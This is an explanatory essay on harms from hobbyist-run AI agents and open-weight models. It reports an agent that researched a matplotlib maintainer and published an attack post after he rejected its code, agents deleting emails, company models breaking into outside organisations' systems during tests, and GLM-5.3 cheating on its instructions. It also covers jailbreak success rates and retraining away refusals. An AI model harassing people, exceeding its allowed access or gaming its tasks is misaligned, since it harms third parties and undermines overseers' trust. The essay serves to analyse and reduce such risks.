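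Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 he rejected a small code change from an OpenClaw agent that called itself MJ Rathbun and used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. The project requires a person to be involved in new contributions, and its maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. In response, the agent researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh called the post an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

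The operator came forward anonymously some days later and described the agent as a "social experiment". Its main task was to find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software, and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually told it something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

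The version of its SOUL.md file that the operator published described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to "stand down" when it was right. The file also included the line "Don't be an asshole", and contained nothing about revenge. The operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had been added to the file, which the agent could edit. So the hostility may have come from the operator's words, the agent's changes to them, or both.

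This operator had followed some of the usual security advice. The agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data safe but did not protect Shambaugh. To attack him, the agent needed only a blog and permission to publish without review. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no company saw everything the agent was doing. That makes it hard to say whose model wrote the attack, or whose safety training failed to prevent it.

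Shambaugh weighed the evidence in a later post and gave these odds:

| What happened | Shambaugh's estimate |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction | 75% |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% |
| A person wrote it while posing as an agent | 5% |

He pointed to a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, and to long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which a person seeking attention would have been less likely to do. But nobody has verified the operator's identity or published full logs, and the personality file could be an invention. The attack was public, so there is no doubt that it happened. The victim, who examined the evidence carefully but could not inspect the operator's machine, judged that the agent probably acted independently.

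The post did some damage. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had read its post and not his. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the affair with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him.

Within days, a hobbyist's agent and Ars Technica, an established publication, had both misrepresented Shambaugh. Ars Technica withdrew its article and admitted the fabrication, much as the theory of reputation predicts for a publication with a name to protect. The agent apologized, but its attack stayed online and its operator remained anonymous.

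### Accidents and deliberate crime

Shambaugh argued that it made little difference whether a person had ordered the attack, because even if one had, a single person with a hundred agents could now harass thousands of people. The distinction makes little difference to victims, but it matters for preventing the next case. Stricter default settings could have stopped the deletions in Yue's inbox, but they would not stop an operator who wants to cause harm and can turn them off.

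Yue, Luo and Bird had accidents, in that none of them wanted the result. Rathbun's operator is harder to classify because, if the operator's account is true, the attack was unintended at first, but leaving the agent running for six more days was a choice. The malicious skills were deliberate crimes, and whoever used Chong's photographs also meant to deceive.

The deliberate cases depended less on an agent's autonomy than the accidents did. A skill that steals keys is ordinary malware that criminals distribute in a new place, and it exploits the access operators have given their agents. Chong's false profile could have existed on any dating site. Agents may have made both schemes cheaper or more effective, but people chose the victims and the method.

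Accidents also dominate the record because of who reports them. Yue and Bird described what their own agents had done, and few people would have known otherwise. A criminal whose agent has defrauded somebody has good reason to keep quiet, and the victim may see only a convincing email. The small number of documented crimes is therefore weak evidence that such crimes are rare, but it isn't evidence that many are hidden either.

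A model company can reduce accidents among all its users by making a model that recognises when an action would hurt a third party. To stop a criminal, the company has to refuse the request or close the account, but Rathbun's operator showed how easily someone can spread an agent's work across several companies.

### What 521 weaknesses measure

Akhond and colleagues looked beyond the famous cases. They began with more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July and used two language models to select 1,218 that might concern security. People then read these and kept 162. The researchers also took 358 issues with a security label from OpenClaw's GitHub page and kept 180 that described a concrete concern. Developers had closed 137 of these.

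The researchers matched each report to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software faults. This produced 521 instances of 59 types of weakness:

| Category | Instances | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | The agent, or an outsider, can do more than it should |
| Exposure | 96 | Private files, keys or chats become visible |
| Injection | 87 | Outside text can change what the agent does |
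| Execution | 61 | A skill or other add-on runs unsafe code |
| Secrets | 35 | Passwords and keys have too little protection |
| Network | 22 | Outsiders can reach a service that should be private |
| Resources | 18 | A loop uses up tokens or computing power |
| Monitoring | 18 | The operator can't find out what the agent did |

Access problems make up 35 percent of the total, which fits the individual cases. Yue's agent could delete when she wanted only suggestions, and Rathbun's could publish without review. Commenters on the Reddit posts seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Of the 543 pieces of security advice the researchers extracted, 27 percent concerned limiting what the agent can reach, while 10 percent concerned human approval. Limits on access also have the advantage of working while the operator is asleep.

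The figure of 521 is not a count of people harmed. One report can receive several labels, and the post about 900 exposed gateways received five. Reddit posts averaged two labels each and GitHub issues about one, largely because a Reddit user may list everything wrong with a typical installation, while a developer usually reports a single fault. Many posts only warn about what could happen. The paper takes its title from one of these, in which a user worries that a malicious email "could" make the agent leak data. Akhond and colleagues say they did not check whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses.

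The study is good evidence of which problems users and developers notice. It can't show how common those problems are, because people with a working agent have little reason to post about its security, and businesses often keep their failures private. The 162 posts were about 0.6 percent of those collected, but that percentage reflects only what people discuss on Reddit.

### Why there is no rate per user

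The number of flaws or exposed machines doesn't show how many people were harmed. A flaw can affect every installation yet harm nobody if developers fix it before criminals learn of it, and an exposed machine might contain nothing worth stealing. Yue, however, lost her emails without an attacker or a flaw of the kind listed in public databases. Even if OpenClaw fixed every reported flaw, an agent with permission to delete could still misread an instruction.

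Incident databases come closer to counting harm, but they mostly count news stories. The OECD's monitor has an entry for the deletion of Yue's emails. Five days later it added *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (OECD, 2026), which covers both an uncontrolled deletion of emails, apparently the same one, and malicious skills. Someone adding up the entries could count Yue twice and miss everyone whose loss was never reported in the news.

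A rate also needs the number of users, which nobody knows. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 operators were known to have suffered a serious loss. That would be about one in 630 of the 63,070 live instances that Censys confirmed in March, or one in 45,000 of the 4.5 million new "claws" that OpenClaw said appeared every week. If only a tenth of victims had come forward, both rates would be ten times as high. The possible rates would then range from one in 63 to one in 45,000, a difference of more than 700 times.

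Even a reliable rate per user would leave out harm to people who weren't using the agent, such as Chong, the person on the waiting list and, in this incident, Shambaugh. Measuring that harm would require information about what agents do to other people, which often only the operator could supply.

### Break-ins by the companies' own models

Model companies have had incidents too, and some were more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an internal test. A professor quoted in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* was alarmed by what the same systems might do in malicious hands. RMIT University's *Anthropic’s Claude hacks outside companies* reports that Anthropic then disclosed unauthorised access by Claude to three organisations' systems during testing, and that OpenAI disclosed access to four. Tidy reports that Meta has also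 admitted such attacks.

These incidents are strong evidence against the idea that hobbyists cause the worst damage. The gym's customer lost a place in a queue, whereas the companies' models broke into other organisations. A model company can run its most capable systems before any hobbyist has access to them. It also employs people to test what those systems can do, but this greater expertise did not prevent the break-ins. Delaying a product would not have prevented them either, because the models were still inside the company. To cover this risk, restraint has to apply to how a company tests and uses a model as well as to when it sells one.

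The counts of seven organisations and one gym cover only disclosed incidents, so they do not show that hobbyists are safer. Nobody has published how many tests the companies ran or how many home-built agents were in use. Companies also keep records of their tests, so they can look for past incidents and tell the victims. No one can do the same for OpenClaw, because its installations send the foundation almost no information. The gym's owners heard about the hole in their booking system because Bird told his agent to write to them.

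Incidents involving hobbyists' agents may still be the hardest to explain and to trace to whoever was responsible. Shambaugh does not know the name of the person whose agent attacked him, while Hugging Face knows which company's models broke into its systems.

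## Whether open-weight models free hobbyists from the model companies

A hobbyist can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it at home. No company then has records to search for past incidents, as it would if the model ran on its servers. The model's maker also can't withdraw it, raise its price or close the hobbyist's account. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes weights gives up these powers permanently.

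A downloaded model keeps any training it had to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. AISI says this is often easy. One person can then publish the altered copy for everyone else. So a hobbyist with a good enough open-weight model can get around both a company's careful training and its limits on access. Withholding a model still limits what hobbyists can do, but only until an open-weight model matches it.

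### Renting a model and running one at home

Many people who use an open-weight model don't run it themselves. They pay a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers and usually charges per token. Renting leaves much of the control in somebody else's hands:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model from a host | Open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can withdraw it? | Its maker | Each host, from its own service | Nobody |
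| Who can check requests? | Its maker | The host | Only the operator |
| Who sets the price? | Its maker | Competing hosts | Sellers of hardware and electricity |
| Who can change what it refuses? | Its maker | The host | The operator |

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, can guard its own hosted service. Other hosts can add filters, and the French company Mistral has published a small one that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. But an operator blocked by one host can rent the same model from another, so the least strict host largely determines what people can do. Someone with more money and skill can also rent a bare server and load the weights onto it.

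### What OpenClaw and Hermes users choose

The best data come from the routing service OpenRouter. OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* ranks models by the tokens they processed over the previous 30 days. These are the top five for OpenClaw and Hermes Agent in late 2026, in trillions of tokens:

| Rank | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 5 Preview, 3.03 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, 12.7 |
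| 2 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, 1.54 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 9.17 |
| 3 | MiniMax M3.1 Flash, 1.41 | Solar Mini 4, 3.91 |
| 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 0.97 | GLM 5.3 Flash, 3.46 |
| 5 | GLM 5.3 Flash, 0.52 | MiniMax M3.1 Flash, 3.27 |

Models from the large American companies handle a small share of the tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the only clearly closed model in OpenClaw's top ten, handled 1.5 percent of that group's tokens. In the Hermes list, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 together handled 7 percent. OpenRouter doesn't mark which of the other models are open-weight, and the maker of a preview model may not have published its weights yet. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports that across all uses of OpenRouter, open-weight models handled 69.1 percent of the tokens in a classified sample, but adds that they are still a fraction of all AI use.

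These OpenRouter rankings can't show what most operators do, because they leave out agents that connect directly to a ChatGPT or Claude subscription and agents that use a model on the operator's own machine. They also count tokens rather than people, so an agent that runs all day on a cheap model counts for more than one that occasionally uses an expensive model. No published survey seems to count the people who run models on their own machines, so the number of hobbyists who no longer depend on any supplier is unknown.

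OpenRouter's data show a great deal of agent work running on models that Anthropic and OpenAI don't control. Price is probably the main reason, since "Flash" in a model's name usually means a smaller, cheaper version. The traffic in the rankings is evidence that operators are leaving the leading American companies, but it doesn't show that they are running models at home, because it goes through a company's servers.

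The move matters for safety even so. GLM-5.3 Flash, which is in both lists, failed more safety checks than any other model in ShellBench.

### GLM-5.3 on a desktop computer

The main obstacle to running a strong model at home is memory. The weights take up roughly:

gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, has 744 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up 744 GB. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a guide to running the model locally, recommends 810 GB of memory to leave room for computation. Almost no home computer has that much, so hobbyists compress the model by storing its parameters less precisely. One of Unsloth's 2-bit versions averages about 2.6 bits per parameter because some parameters keep more precision. It takes up 239 GB and needs 245 GB of memory.

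That just fits on an Apple Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory, leaving 11 GB for the operating system, the agent framework and any other programs. U-M Tech Shop's *Mac Studio, 2026, Apple M5 Ultra, 4TB SSD, 256GB RAM, 80-Core GPU* lists such a machine for $11,219.

Compression also makes the model worse. Unsloth measured how often each compressed version's top choice for the next token matched the original's:

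| Version | Size | Same first choice as the original |
|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 239 GB | 78.5% |
| 3-bit | 343 GB | 88.9% |
| 4-bit | 467 GB | 94.3% |

Many mismatches are harmless, such as a different word with the same meaning, so these figures don't show how often an agent would fail a task. But an agent makes thousands of such choices in a long job, and a few bad ones can ruin it. The 4-bit version is much closer to the original and needs a machine with about 512 GB of memory. Apple dropped its previous 512 GB model in March because of a memory shortage, but in August MacRumors expected it to sell a new one from late October for well over $10,000 (*Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Chip and 512GB of RAM*, 2026). Enthusiasts had already made a version for a single 512 GB Mac, mlx-community's *GLM-5.3-DQ4-Q5-q8*, which comes with instructions for using it in OpenClaw.

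Speed is another problem. *Performance report UD-Q3_K_XL on RTX 5090 + 384GB DDR5*, by SlavikF, describes running GLM-5.2, which is the same size as GLM-5.3, on a workstation with a high-end graphics card. The model read about 15 tokens a second and wrote about 4, so a short prompt and a reply of 3,225 tokens took 14 minutes. Agents have to read much longer prompts. At the same speed, 28,000 tokens of instructions, memory and email would take half an hour to read, and OpenClaw's next routine check would be due before the agent began its reply. A Mac Studio should be faster, and software can save its work on text the model has already read, but a home machine still has trouble running an agent all day.

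Few people would buy the Mac to save money, so most buyers would have to want privacy or independence. ShellBench estimates that running 48 tasks a day on GLM-5.3 Flash through a hosting company costs about $1.30 a day, so the price of the Mac would cover more than 23 years of hosted use. The same tasks on GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $16 a day. Compared with that, the Mac would pay for itself in just under two years, not counting electricity, but its owner would be using a weaker model.

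### The largest models and the smallest

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, has overtaken GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a news report from the Chinese site IThome, that even a 4-bit version takes up about 1.4 TB, so being able to download the model is very different from being able to run it. K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, has the same number of parameters. According to Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, its most compressed version needs 610 GB and writes about 20 tokens a second on data-centre chips.

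Kimi K3.1 Pro is also the best open-weight model on Agent Arena, which scores models on long sessions with real users, but it ranks only thirteenth overall. Agents are meant for long jobs, so this ranking is more relevant to OpenClaw's users than a test of short questions.

Other models are small enough to run on computers people already own. The full GLM-5.3 Flash isn't really one of them, since Unsloth recommends at least 100 GB even for its smallest version. But a 35-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs only about 18 GB for its weights, which a well-equipped laptop can hold. The research group Epoch AI gave a hosted model of that size, Qwen 3.5 Flash from February 2026, a score of 144.9 on its general index of capability, close to the 144.7 it gave Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, which Second Thoughts credits with making coding agents suddenly useful, scored 149.9.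 Newer small models may well have reached that level.

A small model can still be less dependable unsupervised than a larger model with a similar score. In the discussion of *How far behind are open models?*, a programmer with access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote that the small one "forces tight supervision" but still does a lot of boring work well. The programmer liked having to supervise it because this helped them keep understanding their own code, but an operator who wants to leave an agent running overnight would not. Small models also tend to be easier to trick, which is why Steinberger warns against them.

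### How many months behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It counts the days between each open-weight model's release and that of the first public closed model to reach the same score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. No open-weight model had scored higher by 3 December, so the best open-weight model was then 93 days behind, or about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

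Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) put it at 4.4 months for the length of task that a model can complete. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026) found a longer lag for hacking, using GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. More recently, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi performed about as well as a closed model from June on three simulated networks, which makes the lag about five months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private results may be closer to what an operator would notice.

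These estimates all concern the best open-weight models, which are too large to run in almost any home. Small models are further behind. OpenAI's o3 had already passed Qwen 3.5 Flash's score in April 2025, so by Raschka's method Qwen 3.5 Flash was at least ten months behind when it came out. A hobbyist who wants the shortest lag therefore has to rent the model, usually from a host that can enforce rules. Avoiding every supplier means accepting an older level of capability, or spending over $11,000 and still using a compressed model.

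### What a delay buys

Suppose a company withholds a new model and open-weight developers need *L* months to match it. Then:

delay for hobbyists = the shorter of *L* and the time the company withholds the model

If *L* is five months and the company waits two, hobbyists get the capability two months late. If the company waits a year, they get it five months late, and the company's last seven months of waiting don't delay them further. The delay is shorter if a rival company sells an equivalent model first. It can last longer than *L* only if open-weight developers also hold back, which seems unlikely soon. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

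*L* may depend on what the companies do. Some developers train their models partly on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may help explain Kimi's weakness at hacking. Developers can't distill a model that nobody outside the company can query, so if open-weight developers rely heavily on distillation, withholding a model would delay them longer than the current lag implies.

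Mythos is the best example of what defenders can do with a head start. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic that its selected partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived. Anthropic has reasons to stress its own foresight and the dangers of a competitor's model. In results that Unsloth reproduces, GLM-5.3 was well behind Fable 5 on ExploitGym, a test of building working attacks. It succeeded 130 times with a six-hour limit, while Fable 5 succeeded 247 times. The defenders' head start may therefore have lasted longer than Anthropic suggests.

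Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix, which is the best reason to think the delay is worth little. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could cheaply work out attacks on Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. OpenClaw is more exposed than Firefox because its operators install fixes by hand.

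Some people also think withholding models hurts defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

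Papadatos is right about hospitals, but slow defenders also benefit from a delay. If a hospital needs twelve months to secure its systems, and attackers get the capability as soon as a company has it, the hospital is exposed for all twelve. A five-month delay cuts that to seven, which is still bad. The benefit is less clear when defenders have nothing to prepare. Withholding a model that is merely better at managing an inbox postpones some accidents, but also some useful work.

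### Refusals and carefulness

Some open-weight models refuse so little that an operator may not need to alter them. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was given on offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without objecting when British and American government institutes tested it together. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models.

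People can get past the safeguards of closed models too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways to do so with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the makers of those models can block these methods for every user at once, whereas Z.ai can't change the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

Most of the recorded accidents with home-built agents had nothing to do with refusals. When an agent deleted Summer Yue's email, for example, nobody had asked for anything forbidden. Preventing such accidents depends on whether a model follows its instructions and checks before doing damage. In the OpenClaw tests by Li and colleagues, the best open-weight model scored well below Claude Opus 4.6 even with a security add-on. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular also caught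 GLM-5.3 breaking its instructions. This is weaker evidence of a difference between open and closed models, since closed models have misbehaved in tests too.

Carefulness is also more likely than refusals to remain in a model once people can download and retrain it. Criminals have good reason to train away refusals, while ordinary operators have little reason to stop a model from asking before it deletes 400 emails. If Z.ai and Moonshot trained their next models to ask first, that would protect people who run them at home, without any host or model company having to enforce it.
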